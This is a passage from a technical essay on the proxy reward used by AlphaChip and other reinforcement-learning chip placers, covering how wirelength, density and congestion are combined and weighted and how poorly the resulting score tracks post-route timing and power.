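# Proxy metrics in chip placement and what they teach about specifying rewards in reinforcement learning

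## From circuit description to finished layout, and how its quality is measured

Chip placement is the step in integrated circuit design that assigns each component a position on the silicon. Modern circuits hold billions of transistors, and every step of their design now relies on software called electronic design automation (EDA), according to *VLSI Physical Design* (Kahng, Lienig and colleagues, 2022). Since 2020, researchers have also trained placement programs with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score called the reward. Google's AlphaChip, published in 2021, is the best known, and researchers still dispute whether it beats older methods.

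A chip company judges a placement by the speed, power consumption and area of the resulting chip. Those qualities depend on wiring and repairs that come after placement, and computing them can take hours. Placement programs therefore optimise proxies, which are quick estimates, chiefly of how much wire the layout will need and how crowded it will be. Users of RL in other fields also rely on proxies, since the reward a program can compute is often not quite what its designers want. In chip design, though, anyone with the tools and the time can run the full calculation and see how far off the proxy was.

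### The design flow, step by step

Engineers describe the circuit's behaviour in a language such as Verilog, and *logic synthesis* turns the description into a netlist, which lists the circuit's components and the connections between them, called nets. Most components are standard cells, small logic elements such as a single NAND gate. A few are macros, large pre-designed blocks, often memories, that go onto the chip as one piece. *Benchmarking End-to-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of the processor core ariane133, a common test case in placement research, that has 132 macros, about 169,000 cells and 185,000 nets. Synthesis does not set the components' positions, so the lengths of the wires are still undetermined.

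*Floorplanning* fixes the outline of the chip or block, the positions of the pins through which signals enter and leave, and the metal grid that delivers power. It must also leave empty space, because later steps will add cells and enlarge others.

*Macro placement*, the step that AlphaChip automates, fixes the positions of the macros before the standard cells are placed. There are few macros, but each is much larger than a standard cell and everything else has to fit around them, so a poor placement constrains all the later steps.

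*Standard-cell placement* has two passes. Global placement starts with most cells in a few dense clusters and gradually spreads them out, allowing some overlap. According to Kahng and colleagues, programs commonly limit this overlap by laying a grid over the chip and capping the total component area in each square at the area available. A square's density is the share of it that is filled. Detailed placement then moves each cell to a legal slot in a row and tries small local swaps. After this, every component has a position, but the wires have not been laid out.

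Most digital circuits run on a clock, a signal that ticks at a fixed interval. Each tick triggers the registers, which hold values until the next one. *Clock tree synthesis* builds the branching network of wires and amplifiers that carries the clock signal to every register. Before this step, timing calculations typically assume that each tick reaches all registers at once. Afterwards, they can include the differences in arrival time, and the tools can check for data signals that arrive too early as well as too late.

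*Global routing* divides the chip into regions and plans which regions each wire will cross. It also produces a congestion map, which compares each region's demand for wiring with the tracks available there. Where demand is too high, the router removes planned wires and plans them again until the worst congestion eases. The flow then assigns each planned wire to a metal layer, which makes the delay estimates more accurate because layers differ in resistance and capacitance. *Detailed routing* then sets each wire's exact path along the tracks.

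*Post-route optimisation* is the last chance to fix timing problems before verification and manufacturing. The tools calculate the electrical properties of the real wires, recheck the timing of the paths and make small local changes, known as engineering change orders. These changes disturb as little of the layout as possible to avoid creating new faults.

The straight sequence is a simplification. The flow that Kahng and colleagues describe has timing checks between most steps, and a design that fails one can go back to global placement or even logic synthesis.

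### Slack, power, area and rule violations

A signal must travel from one register, through gates and wires, to the next register within one clock period, the time between two ticks of the clock. The slack of a path is the time allowed minus the time the signal takes. If the clock period is 1.3 nanoseconds (ns) and the signal takes 1.4 ns, the slack is 1.3 − 1.4 = −0.1 ns. Negative slack means the signal arrives late and the register may store a wrong value, so the designers must either speed up the path or slow down the clock. In practice, the time allowed is slightly shorter than the clock period because a register's input must hold still for a moment before the tick.

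Placement papers often summarize slack in two ways. Worst negative slack (WNS) is the smallest slack of any path. Total negative slack (TNS) is the sum of the negative slacks, counting each path's end point once. If three end points have slacks of −0.1, −0.3 and +0.2 ns, WNS is −0.3 ns and TNS is −0.4 ns, because the positive slack does not offset the negative ones. In a tutorial from OpenROAD, an open-source project with a complete set of design tools, a small processor core called ibex goes through the whole flow with a 17.4 ns clock and ends up with a WNS of −0.99 ns and a TNS of −1.29 ns. One end point thus accounts for about three quarters of the total shortfall, and the core would need a clock period of about 18.4 ns to meet its deadlines.

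WNS determines how fast the chip can run, while TNS better indicates how much repair work is left. Either can improve while the other gets worse. WNS depends on a single path out of a great many, so it is hard to estimate from totals such as total wire length. Wang and colleagues point out that a program that shortens the wiring of the whole chip may miss the few paths that determine timing.

A chip's power has three parts: internal power, which the cells use when they operate; switching power, which charges and discharges wires and cell inputs; and leakage power, which is lost even when the cells are idle. For ibex the total is 32.5 milliwatts, of which 54 per cent is switching power and nearly all the rest is internal power. Longer wires have more capacitance to charge, which is one reason to expect a link between wirelength and power.

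Area can mean the total area of the components or the area within the chip's outline, and comparisons have to distinguish the two. OpenROAD's report for ibex gives the component area, which is 191,262 square micrometres, or 30 per cent of the space available. That figure changes when the tools add or enlarge cells. *PPAPlace* (Chen and Han, 2026) leaves area out of one of its analyses because the floorplan fixes the outline, so the area is the same for every placement of a given circuit.

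Engineers call these measures PPA, for power, performance and area, where performance mostly means timing. A layout must also obey the manufacturer's design rules, such as a minimum width for wires and a minimum spacing between them. In a small example from OpenROAD's tutorial, two cells sit at identical coordinates and the router finishes with seven violations. Moving one of the cells removes all seven. A chip with unresolved violations is not ready to manufacture, even if its timing is excellent. Researchers judge a proxy against the post-route result, which is the set of figures the tools report once all the wires exist.

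### How later tools compensate for a placement

A wire's delay grows with its resistance multiplied by its capacitance, and both are proportional to length. Doubling a wire's length therefore roughly quadruples its delay. A buffer, a cell that does no logic and only amplifies the signal, changes this. Put one in the middle of a long wire and each half has a quarter of the original delay, so the two halves together take half as long, plus the time the buffer itself needs. For a wire with buffers at the best spacing, Kahng and colleagues give the delay as

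$$t = L\left(R_B C_w + R_w C_B + \sqrt{2 R_B C_B R_w C_w}\right)$$

where $L$ is the length, $R_B$ and $C_B$ are the resistance and capacitance of the buffer, and $R_w$ and $C_w$ those of the wire per unit of length. The delay now grows in proportion to length instead of with its square. Distance still costs time, but two components that a placer has left far apart do much less damage than the bare wire between them would suggest.

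The tools can also swap a weak cell for a stronger version of itself. In an example from OpenROAD's tutorial, a path through five buffers takes 1.809 ns under a clock of 0.3 ns, which is too short for any repair to meet. The repair command inserts 4 buffers, resizes 16 cells, and stops without meeting the deadline. With the clock relaxed to 0.9 ns and a second round of repair, the same path takes 0.710 ns, about three fifths less than at first, and meets its deadline by about 0.02 ns. The example overstates the typical gain, since the path began with the weakest buffers in the library, but industrial flows make the same kinds of repair.

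These repairs only partly make up for a poor placement. Buffers take up room and draw power, and according to the manual for OpenROAD's *Gate Resizer*, the program that makes the repairs, it stops once the cells fill a set share of the chip. It works on the worst path first and then on the other late ones, so its effort goes where the placement did most harm. It also has to begin before the wires are routed, and the manual warns that estimates based on placement cannot accurately predict the routed wires' electrical properties. Users can add a margin to "over-repair" the design.

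The final timing therefore depends on both the placement and the repairs it required, so a timing difference between two placements can shrink or reverse by the end. Google's first paper on its method, *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020), raised this problem with a 2019 program by Huang and colleagues that predicted design-rule violations from macro positions. The paper argued that placement and routing can change so much during optimisation that the prediction no longer holds. The same objection applies to any other score computed straight after macro placement, including Google's.

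### The kinds of placer

Human experts place macros by hand with design tools and can spend weeks on repeated attempts. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a layout, such as swapping two macros. It keeps changes that improve the score and accepts worse ones less and less often as the run goes on. Analytical placers, such as the academic programs RePlAce and DREAMPlace, write the score as a smooth function of all the coordinates and follow its gradient, the direction of steepest improvement. RL placers train a neural network to position the macros, usually one at a time. Commercial design suites include their own placers. The most important one for the AlphaChip comparisons is Cadence's Concurrent Macro Placer, which has been part of Innovus since 2019 and places macros and standard cells together.

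In RL, a *policy*, usually a neural network, picks an *action* based on the current situation. After one or more actions, it receives a number called the *reward*. Training adjusts the policy to make actions that led to a higher reward more likely.

For Google's placer, the state is the netlist and the layout so far. Each action places one macro in a square of a grid, starting with the largest. The reward is zero until the last macro is placed. A fast method then places the standard cells roughly, in clusters, and the program computes the proxy cost, a weighted sum of quick estimates. The final reward is the negative of this cost. Mirhoseini and colleagues argue that the advantage over older methods is that a trained policy can apply what it learned on earlier chips to a new one, while annealing and analytical placers start from scratch each time.

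### What a full evaluation costs

Chen and Han measured the time needed to score one placement at successive points in the flow, averaged over ten circuits with 33,000 to 427,000 cells. The fastest score to compute is half-perimeter wirelength (HPWL), which needs only the cells' positions. It is the sum, over all nets, of half the perimeter of the smallest box around each net's pins.

| Score | Average time per placement |
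|---|---|
| HPWL | under 0.01 hours |
| Timing estimate before clock tree synthesis | 0.08 hours |
| Timing after clock tree synthesis | 0.14 hours |
| Timing after global routing | 0.20 hours |
| Result after detailed routing | 3.7 hours |

Detailed routing takes nearly all of the time. The total depends heavily on the design. The ibex core goes through the entire flow in about eight minutes on an eight-core machine, while Mirhoseini and colleagues say that evaluating a single industrial design takes many hours and sometimes over a day.

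Spending 3.7 hours on each layout is a nuisance for a human expert who tries a few dozen, but it is prohibitive for RL. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2025) ran Google's public code with 256 complete placements per round of training. The code's documentation suggests 200 rounds, so one training run needs 51,200 placements, or more than 21 years of computing at 3.7 hours each. Cheng and colleagues had 256 jobs generating placements in parallel, but even if each job could run its own copy of the full flow, training on one circuit would take about a month. Scoring after global routing would cut that to roughly 40 hours, so the obstacle is computing time, and some intermediate measurements take less of it than the final one.

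Google's team chose a proxy that is quick to compute. Mirhoseini and colleagues call the output of the commercial design tool the "true reward". They say that the reward used in its place during training should ideally take a few milliseconds to compute and must correlate positively with the true reward. *Placement Optimization with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) says that without this correlation, "we are solving the wrong problem".

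## Writing the reward: how wirelength, density and congestion become one number

Because AlphaChip is trained to lower its proxy cost, small choices in how the program defines and weights wirelength, density and congestion can change which layouts score best.

Google released its training code in January 2022 but kept the cost calculation in a compiled program that outsiders could run but not read. A group at the University of California, San Diego, reconstructed the calculation with help from Google engineers. *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) gives the formulas, and TILOS's project log, *Our Progress*, records how the group found them. On Google's own test case, the reconstructed density and congestion scores match Google's to six decimal places. The formulas therefore reliably describe the released code, though they differ in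 places from Google's papers.

### How AlphaChip builds a layout

The program first divides the chip area into a grid of up to 128 rows and 128 columns, choosing the numbers to limit wasted space. Mirhoseini and colleagues used about 30 of each on average. The grid for Google's public test case, a version of the Ariane processor core, has 35 columns and 33 rows, or 1,155 cells.

Next, the program groups the standard cells into clusters, because positioning each cell separately for every trial layout would take too long. It uses a partitioning program called hMETIS, which splits as few nets between clusters as it can. In the public Ariane design, about 83,000 cells become 799 clusters. The released code also uses cell positions from an earlier placement by a commercial tool to form the clusters, and this later became part of the dispute.

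The policy network then places the macros one at a time, starting with the largest, which might not fit once smaller ones have taken the space. For each macro, the network assigns a probability to every square. The program rules out squares where the macro would overlap another or push the density over a limit, and picks from the rest. The public Ariane design has 133 macros, so a layout takes 133 decisions.

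With the macros fixed, a force-directed method positions the clusters. It treats connections as springs that pull components together more strongly the farther apart they are, and it pushes overlapping components apart. All clusters start at the centre of the chip. In each step, the program adds up the forces on every cluster and moves it a short, capped distance. According to Google's *Circuit training for Ariane RISC-V*, the default is three rounds of 100 steps. The first round has no repulsion, so clusters gather near the components they connect to. The other two have strong repulsion and very weak attraction, which spreads the clusters out.

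The policy receives its reward only then. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a training algorithm, adjusts the network in small steps to make decisions that led to better scores more likely. PPO has only one number per layout for distinguishing good decisions from bad ones among all 133.

### The case for an approximate score

Mirhoseini and colleagues defined the true reward to cover the commercial tool's whole output: wirelength, congestion, density, power, timing and area. In 2020 they estimated that RL needs hundreds of thousands of examples to learn well, far more than the tool can evaluate, so they needed a fast substitute that correlates with the true reward.

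They chose wirelength because it is quick to compute and, they argued, correlates with power and timing. In support, they pointed out that their layouts did well on power and timing even though the reward contained neither. That is evidence that the method can produce good layouts, but establishing that a lower proxy cost usually means a better layout would require comparing many layouts of the same circuit.

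Google's public accounts vary in how much of this they convey. Google Research's *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a "fast-but-approximate reward signal". Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* describes a reward based on the quality of the final layout, which is true only if quality is measured by the proxy cost.

### Wirelength

For a single net $i$, HPWL is the width plus the height of the box around its pins:

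$$\text{HPWL}(i) = (x_{\max} - x_{\min}) + (y_{\max} - y_{\min})$$

A net with pins at (2, 3), (7, 4) and (4, 9) has a bounding box 7 − 2 = 5 wide and 9 − 3 = 6 high, so its HPWL is 11. A real wire could have exactly this length if it joined all three pins at (4, 4), with branches of length 3, 3 and 5.

For nets with two or three pins, HPWL always equals the shortest possible length of wire running only horizontally and vertically. With four or more pins, it can be too low. Four pins at the corners of a square with sides of 10 have an HPWL of 20, but connecting them takes at least 30. Mirhoseini and colleagues therefore multiplied each net's HPWL by a factor that grows with the number of pins. The released code has a weight in the same position, but its default is 1, according to TILOS's *Plc client*, the documentation for the reconstructed program. For pins on clusters, the weight is the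 number of connections the net represents. The papers also add 1 to both the width and the height of the box, which would change the earlier example from 11 to 13, but the code does not.

To make the total independent of the chip's size, the code averages over the nets and divides by the width $W$ plus the height $H$ of the chip area:

$$\text{Wirelength} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{w_i\,\text{HPWL}(i)}{W + H}$$

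Here $N$ is the number of nets, adjusted for the weights $w_i$. If the three-pin net were the only one on a 20 by 20 chip, the wirelength cost would be 11/40, or 0.275. Google's best reported layout of the public Ariane has a wirelength cost of 0.098. Its chip area measures about 357 by 357 micrometres, so the average net has a half-perimeter of about 70 micrometres.

These calculations use the clusters' rough positions and treat every wire from a cluster as starting at the cluster's centre. They leave out wires within a cluster.

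### Congestion

A reward based only on wirelength would favour packing connected components together, even where the wires between them could not fit. To estimate congestion, the program draws a quick route for each net across the grid:

- A net whose pins all lie in one square adds nothing.
- A net that touches two squares gets an L-shaped route.
- A net that touches three squares gets one of several patterns, depending on their relative positions.
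- For a net that touches more, the program draws a separate route from the square where the signal starts to each of the others.

The last rule tends to overstate demand. If a signal goes to three places in the same direction, a real router can run one wire most of the way and branch near the end, while the estimate may count three wires side by side.

The program then works out what share of each square's wiring tracks these routes use, with separate figures for horizontal and vertical wires. It smooths the figures by spreading demand over neighbouring squares, and adds the tracks that macros take up. For a square $g$, the horizontal value is

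$$H_g = H_g^{\text{nets}} + H_g^{\text{macros}}$$

and the vertical value $V_g$ has the same form. The 1,155 squares of the public Ariane yield 2,310 values. The congestion cost is the average of the highest 5 per cent, which is about 115 values.

Averaging over the worst squares makes sense because spare tracks in one corner do not relieve an overcrowded region elsewhere. The share of squares to include is less obvious. Both Google papers specify the top 10 per cent, but the code uses the top 5 per cent, which gives a higher number whenever the worst squares differ in congestion. Smoothing also changes the score. For a single layout of the public Ariane, TILOS lists a congestion cost of 3.39 without smoothing and 2.66 with a smoothing range of two squares. The San Diego group regarded such discrepancies as minor for its own assessment, but congestion scores from two programs are comparable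 only if the settings agree.

Many other placers use a simpler estimate called RUDY, short for rectangular uniform wire density. It does not choose a route. It takes the net's HPWL as the amount of wire and spreads it evenly over the net's box. For a box of width $w_i$ and height $h_i$, and wires of width $d$, the share of the box that wire covers is

$$\text{RUDY}(i) = \frac{d\,(w_i + h_i)}{w_i h_i}$$

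The three-pin net above has 11 units of wire in a box with an area of 30. If the wire is 0.1 units wide, it covers 1.1/30, or 3.7 per cent, of the box. Adding up all the nets gives a map of demand. An L-shaped route puts all of a net's demand in a few squares, which may be the wrong ones. RUDY spreads it over every square the wire might cross. Agnesina, presenting Nvidia's placer AutoDMP, described a version of RUDY that adds the demand from macros, smooths the map and averages the most congested 10 per cent. AutoDMP also weights each net's HPWL by its pin count, the correction that the released AlphaChip code lacks.

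### Density

Overlapping components count twice towards a square's density, so the value can exceed 1. The program averages the densest 10 per cent of squares and then halves the result. The San Diego group's documentation includes the halving, but the definition in Cheng and colleagues' 2023 paper omits it, so someone who reimplemented the reward from the paper alone would give density twice its intended influence.

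Because of the halving, the density cost of 0.511 for Google's best Ariane layout means that the densest tenth of the squares are about 102 per cent full on average. A square that lies entirely under a macro has a density of 1, so any layout with many such squares has a density cost of at least 0.5. No policy could therefore remove most of the 0.511.

### The sum for one processor

The proxy cost combines the three estimates:

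$$\text{Proxy cost} = \text{Wirelength} + \gamma\,\text{Density} + \lambda\,\text{Congestion}$$

Google engineers advised the San Diego group to set both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ to 0.5. For Google's best Ariane layout, this gives

$$0.098 + 0.5 \times 0.511 + 0.5 \times 0.868 = 0.787$$

Wirelength contributes about an eighth of the total, density a third and congestion more than half.

These shares are only a rough guide to influence, because a constant part of a term does not affect which layout scores best. How much each term varies between layouts is a better guide. Google trained on this circuit nine times, using three random seeds three times each. Across the nine best layouts, the standard deviation was 0.0036 for the wirelength cost and, after multiplying by 0.5, about 0.028 for density and 0.032 for congestion. Differences between these layouts' scores therefore came almost entirely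 from density and congestion. The balance may be different early in training, when layouts are much worse.

### How the specification changed

The reward in Mirhoseini and colleagues (2020) had two terms, wirelength and congestion, with a congestion weight of 0.01. Density was a hard limit, so the policy could not place a macro where it would fill a square beyond 60 per cent of a set measure of capacity. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) kept this limit and also added density to the reward with a weight of 0.01, while still describing density as a hard constraint.

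In the repository, Google set the density weight to 1.0 and the congestion weight to 0.5, and commented that both had been 0.1 in the paper, but the text of the *Nature* paper gives 0.01 for both. In August 2022, Google engineers told the San Diego group that the company's internal runs used a density weight of 0.5. The table shows the result of applying each set of weights to the same Ariane layout.

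| Source of the weights | Density weight | Congestion weight | Proxy cost | Share from wirelength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the *Nature* paper | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.111 | 88% |
| Paper's values according to the repository | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.236 | 41% |
| Google engineers' advice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.787 | 12% |
| Repository default | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.043 | 9% |

Across the table, the reward ranges from nearly all wirelength to nearly all crowding, which can change how runs rank. Of Google's nine runs, the fifth has the shortest wires, with a wirelength cost of 0.0963, but also the highest density. It ranks third with weights of 0.01 and last with weights of 0.5.

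The figure of 0.01 may be a slip in the *Nature* paper. Mirhoseini and colleagues tested several congestion weights on one block of a TPU, Google's AI chip, and checked the results with the commercial tool. Higher weights reduced congestion up to a point but lengthened the wires. The team called 0.1, which also helped timing, the "sweet spot". One of their charts shows placement costs for a TPU block on an axis from 0.125 to 0.25. Their earlier paper had reported wirelength costs of 0.024 to 0.047 and congestion costs of 0.78 to 0.96 for such blocks. If density was about 0.5, as on Ariane, weights of 0.1 would give totals of roughly 0.15 to 0.18, within the chart's range, while weights of 0.01 would give about 0.04 to 0.06. The chart therefore fits the repository's account better, although the block it shows may have been unusual.

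Google later increased the weights because larger values made training from scratch more stable on Ariane, which differs from the TPU blocks for which the team had chosen the original values. Stability is a sensible goal for training, but changing the weights also changes which finished layout counts as best, so the new values need a fresh check against the commercial tool's results.

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) retrained AlphaChip with different density and congestion weights on two older benchmark circuits. On ibm09, lowering both weights from 0.5 to 0.01 had the expected effect: the wirelength cost fell by 3 per cent and the congestion cost rose by 15 per cent. On ibm15, the wirelength cost fell by 10 per cent, but the congestion cost also fell slightly. The weights alone therefore do not determine the trade-off a training run will reach.

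Other projects have since used different weights. The A2Perf benchmark suite weights density and congestion at 0.01 each, according to the Farama Foundation's *Ariane*. A placement contest weighted both at 0.5, according to naveenvenkat's *How team Archgen Ranked First in the HRT (Hudson River Trading)*. Because the weights differ, the two projects' totals are not comparable, even for the same layout.

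Changing the weights also changes the scale of the reward, so every constant in it has to be rechecked, including the penalty for failure. In A2Perf, an infeasible placement receives a reward of −1.0. With weights of 0.01, Google's best Ariane layout would receive about −0.11, so failing would be clearly worse. With the repository's default weights, the same layout would receive −1.04, and a policy facing the same penalty would do slightly better by failing.

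### What the reward leaves out

The proxy cost contains no term for timing or power. It influences them only through wirelength, density and congestion, and it counts every micrometre of wire equally. Suppose a change shortens 100 nets by 1 micrometre each and lengthens one net by 50. Total wirelength falls by 50 micrometres, so the wirelength cost improves. But if the lengthened net is on the chip's slowest path and the shortened nets are not, the chip gets slower.

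RL does not require leaving timing out of the reward. Mirhoseini and colleagues presented RL's ability to optimise measures with no smooth formula, such as congestion and timing, as an advantage. The obstacle is computing time. Chen and Han's earliest timing estimate took about five minutes per placement. Google's settings for Ariane call for 200 rounds of 1,024 placements each, or 204,800 placements, which at that rate would take about 67 hours on 256 parallel jobs. That is slower than computing the proxy cost but not impossible, although a timing estimate made before routing has errors of its own.

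Timing could also reach the policy through its inputs. The network receives an adjacency matrix, a table of connections that shows which components belong together. Mirhoseini and colleagues based the strength of each connection on register distance, which is roughly the number of registers a signal passes between two components. The strength is $2^{-d}$ for a distance $d$ of up to 4, and zero beyond that. This carries timing information because a signal between two components with no register between them has to arrive within a single clock period, which is risky if they are placed far apart.

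Cheng and colleagues found that the released code counts only direct connections. If a memory sends a signal through a cluster of logic to a second memory within one clock period, the paper's rule gives the two memories a full-strength connection, but the code gives them none because no net joins them directly. The network can recover some of the missing information because it passes information along chains of connections, but it cannot tell a chain with registers from one without. The discrepancy affects what the policy can learn about a circuit, but not the reward. Even with the paper's matrix, a policy would get no extra reward for better timing unless the layout also improved on wirelength, density or congestion.

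### Rewards in other RL placers

MaskPlace (2022) changed this design by giving a reward after every macro instead of one at the end. Each reward reflects how much the new macro adds to the HPWL of the nets. MaskPlace also treats congestion, which it estimates with RUDY, as a limit rather than a term in a weighted sum. This removes one arbitrary weight, but someone still has to choose the limit. HPWL computed from macros alone also ignores most of the wiring.

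DeepPR, from 2021, trains macro placement and routing together, so its placer can learn from routed wires instead of from bounding boxes around pins. The routing is still much simpler than a commercial tool's and omits the repairs that follow routing in a real flow.

A multi-objective RL method from 2022 trains one model over many combinations of weights, so that an engineer can pick the balance afterwards and compare the resulting layouts. This helps when nobody knows the right weights in advance, as long as some combination of the available terms favours layouts that turn out well after routing.

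## Testing whether the reward tracks the finished chip

Mirhoseini and colleagues required any proxy to correlate positively with the true reward. Anyone with the design tools can test this by running a varied set of placements through the full flow and comparing the proxy's ranking with the ranking of the finished results.

### How to run the test

All the placements must be of the same circuit. Large circuits need more wire than small ones at every stage of the flow, so a set that mixes circuits can show a strong correlation even if the score cannot rank two layouts of one design. In Cheng and colleagues' 2023 results with simulated annealing at 45 nanometres (nm), routed wirelength was about 4 metres for the Ariane processor, 31 metres for the larger BlackParrot and 126 metres for MemPool Group. Almost any estimate of total wire would put those three in the right order. *EGGPlacer* (2026),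 which presents a diffusion-based placer, warns against pooling raw values for this reason.

Every step after macro placement has to use the same netlist, clock, tool version and settings. Cheng and colleagues loaded each set of macro positions into Innovus, removed all the standard cells, and used it to place them again before building the clock tree, routing and repairing. The final layout therefore did not use the rough cluster positions that AlphaChip used to compute its reward.

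Some placements will fail to finish. Chen and Han ran 1,000 configurations of the placer DREAMPlace on each of ten circuits, and only about 65 per cent completed placement and the rest of the flow. A tester who drops the failures won't learn whether the proxy would have flagged them. Since the test compares rankings, the tester can rank failed layouts last.

The usual measure of agreement is Kendall's tau. For $n$ placements, it compares every possible pair:

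$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs that the proxy and the final result rank in the same order, and $D$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. Three of Cheng and colleagues' AlphaChip layouts have proxy costs of 0.934, 0.945 and 0.946, and TNS of −60, −163 and −124 ns. The proxy correctly ranks the first layout above the other two but reverses those two, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Without ties, the share of pairs in the right order is $(1+\tau)/2$, which is two thirds here.

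Spearman's rho, which uses the differences in rank, gives 0.5 for the same three layouts, so a tau of 0.4 means closer agreement than a rho of 0.4. Pearson's correlation uses the raw values, so a single extreme layout can dominate it. In the figures below for proxy cost and Spearman's rho, a positive value means a better score goes with a better result.

### Thirty AlphaChip layouts of one processor

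In their 2025 study, Cheng and colleagues collected 30 placements of Ariane that AlphaChip produced after training from scratch, each with a proxy cost below 1.0. They used ASAP7, an academic model of a 7 nm manufacturing process. Their 2023 study had used 15 placements at 45 nm, each with a proxy cost below 0.9.

| Post-route result | Tau with proxy cost, 2023 | Tau with proxy cost, 2025 | Pairs in the right order, 2025 |
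|---|---|---|---|
| Routed wirelength | 0.26 | 0.40 | 70% |
| Power | 0.05 | 0.32 | 66% |
| WNS | 0.20 | 0.05 | 53% |
| TNS | 0.05 | 0.09 | 55% |

Guessing would get half the pairs right. At 7 nm, the proxy cost did clearly better than guessing for wirelength and power, but barely better for timing. It also tracked wirelength and power better than any of the three terms it adds up. None of those terms tracked timing well. Congestion did best, with a tau of 0.12 for WNS and 0.15 for TNS.

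Cheng and colleagues concluded that relying on this proxy "is not a sound physical design strategy". How far the numbers support that depends partly on sample size. If a proxy had no relation to the result at all, tau would still scatter around zero from one sample to the next, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)}}$$

The standard error of tau is 0.19 for 15 placements and 0.13 for 30. The 2025 figures for wirelength and power are about 3.1 and 2.5 standard errors above zero, so those correlations are probably real. The timing figures are consistent with a true tau of zero, but also with one of 0.3. The differences between the two studies, including the apparent drop for WNS, are small enough to be chance. Cutting the standard error to 0.05 would take about 180 placements.

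In the 2025 study, Cheng and colleagues also trained AlphaChip nine times on the same 7 nm Ariane, three times from each of three random seeds. Across those nine layouts, tau between proxy cost and TNS is 0.72, compared with 0.09 for the 30. Someone who had only the nine might have wrongly concluded that the proxy predicts timing very well. One seed produced both the three highest costs and the three worst TNS figures, so the nine runs are less informative than nine independent ones would be. For ten annealing layouts of the same circuit, tau is 0.29.

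### The objection that every layout was already good

In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) raised several objections to the 2023 correlation study. One was that its cut-off at 0.9 excluded most of the layouts in Cheng and colleagues' own main comparison. Removing the poor layouts does lower a correlation, much as height predicts success less well among professional basketball players than among the general public.

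The 2023 cut-off of 0.9 mattered because AlphaChip's 18 training runs on the 45 nm Ariane had an average proxy cost of 0.893, which put the limit near the middle of its normal results. The 2025 limit of 1.0 probably mattered less, since the nine repeated runs all scored between 0.934 and 0.965. The 30 layouts were still similar because they were all finished layouts of one circuit, produced by one placer.

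A standard correction estimates how much this could matter. It assumes that the proxy and the result follow a bivariate normal distribution, in which both have bell curves and a straight-line relation. Tau then corresponds to a Pearson correlation of $r = \sin(\pi\tau/2)$. If $u$ is the spread of proxy costs in the selected set divided by the spread in the full set, the correlation in the full set is

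$$r_{\text{full}} = \frac{r/u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2/u^2}}$$

The 2025 taus correspond to an $r$ of 0.59 for routed wirelength, 0.14 for TNS and 0.08 for WNS. If the full set were twice as spread out, these would rise to 0.83, 0.27 and 0.16. Restricted range could therefore be hiding a strong correlation with wirelength, but these estimates don't suggest that it is hiding one with timing.

Cheng and colleagues' 2023 comparison of placers allows a rough check over a wider range of proxy costs. For each of six test cases, they computed the proxy cost and post-route results of five or six layouts from AlphaChip, annealing, a commercial tool, academic placers and human experts. On the 45 nm Ariane, the proxy costs run from 0.75 to 1.45, yet tau between proxy cost and routed wirelength is −0.07. The average over the six test cases is also about −0.07. The check is imperfect because only AlphaChip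 and annealing minimised the proxy cost directly. Still, the results suggest that the proxy is a poor way to choose between layouts from different placers, even if it is useful for comparing layouts from the same placer.

The range of layout quality over which the reward needs to track the finished chip depends on how the reward is used. Early in training, it has to separate terrible layouts from passable ones, and a crude score may be enough. Late in training, and when an engineer picks the final layout, all the candidates are good, so the reward has to track differences within that narrow group.

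Goldie and colleagues also objected that the 2023 study used only one circuit, in an old 45 nm technology for which the density and congestion weights probably needed adjusting. The 2025 study used 7 nm technology and still found little correlation with timing, although it also covered only one circuit and used an academic process model instead of a real factory's. New weights could help, but no term had a tau above 0.15 with either timing measure, so reweighting the terms would predict timing well only if their errors cancelled out.

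Goldie and colleagues also argued more broadly that weak proxies are normal in machine learning. Language models, for example, learn by guessing the next word, a noisy signal that works when the noise averages out over many examples. This argument is weaker for chip placement, because the proxy cost has no term for timing, and computing it more often does not add one. They also cited AutoDMP, which used similar wirelength, density and congestion costs, and said its developers had found that these costs correlate with final results.

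### Wirelength before and after the standard cells

The test can also be split into two stages, which check whether an early wirelength score predicts the length of the finished wires and whether that length predicts timing. Wang and colleagues examined both with ChiPBench, their benchmark of 20 circuits, published at NeurIPS in 2025. Using Pearson correlations, they found that HPWL computed after the standard cells were in place correlated well with routed wirelength, while macro HPWL did not. Wirelength correlated only weakly with timing. The correlation between macro HPWL and WNS was −0.08, close to zero.

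*EGGPlacer* compared four configurations of its placer on each circuit and computed Spearman correlations between HPWL and routed wirelength. For macro HPWL, the average correlation within a circuit was −0.42, so layouts with shorter macro wirelength tended to have longer routed wirelength. For HPWL after cell placement, the average was 0.52. These results show that macro HPWL can rank layouts in the wrong order even when they all come from the same placer. However, four configurations per circuit is a very small sample, and the paper does not suggest that longer macro wirelength causes shorter routes or that the pattern holds for other placers.

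Macro HPWL remains popular because it is quick to compute. *BBOPlace-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for placers that search by trial and error, treats HPWL after cell placement as closer to final performance but notes that it takes much longer, since the program has to place all the cells first. AlphaChip's reward is a compromise that includes the cells, but only in rough clusters.

Lowering estimated wirelength does not guarantee better timing. *Mixed-Size Placement Initialization via Stiefel-Manifold Sequential Subspace Optimization* (2026) describes a way to choose better starting positions for DREAMPlace. The method reduced both estimated and routed wirelength, but on a version of Ariane the WNS got worse, to −0.263 ns. The paper attributes this to delays on particular paths.

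### How late in the flow a score becomes reliable

If placement scores are a poor guide to timing, it matters how much of the flow has to run before a score becomes useful. Chen and Han measured this directly in a 2026 study, as part of their work on a placer that learns to predict timing.

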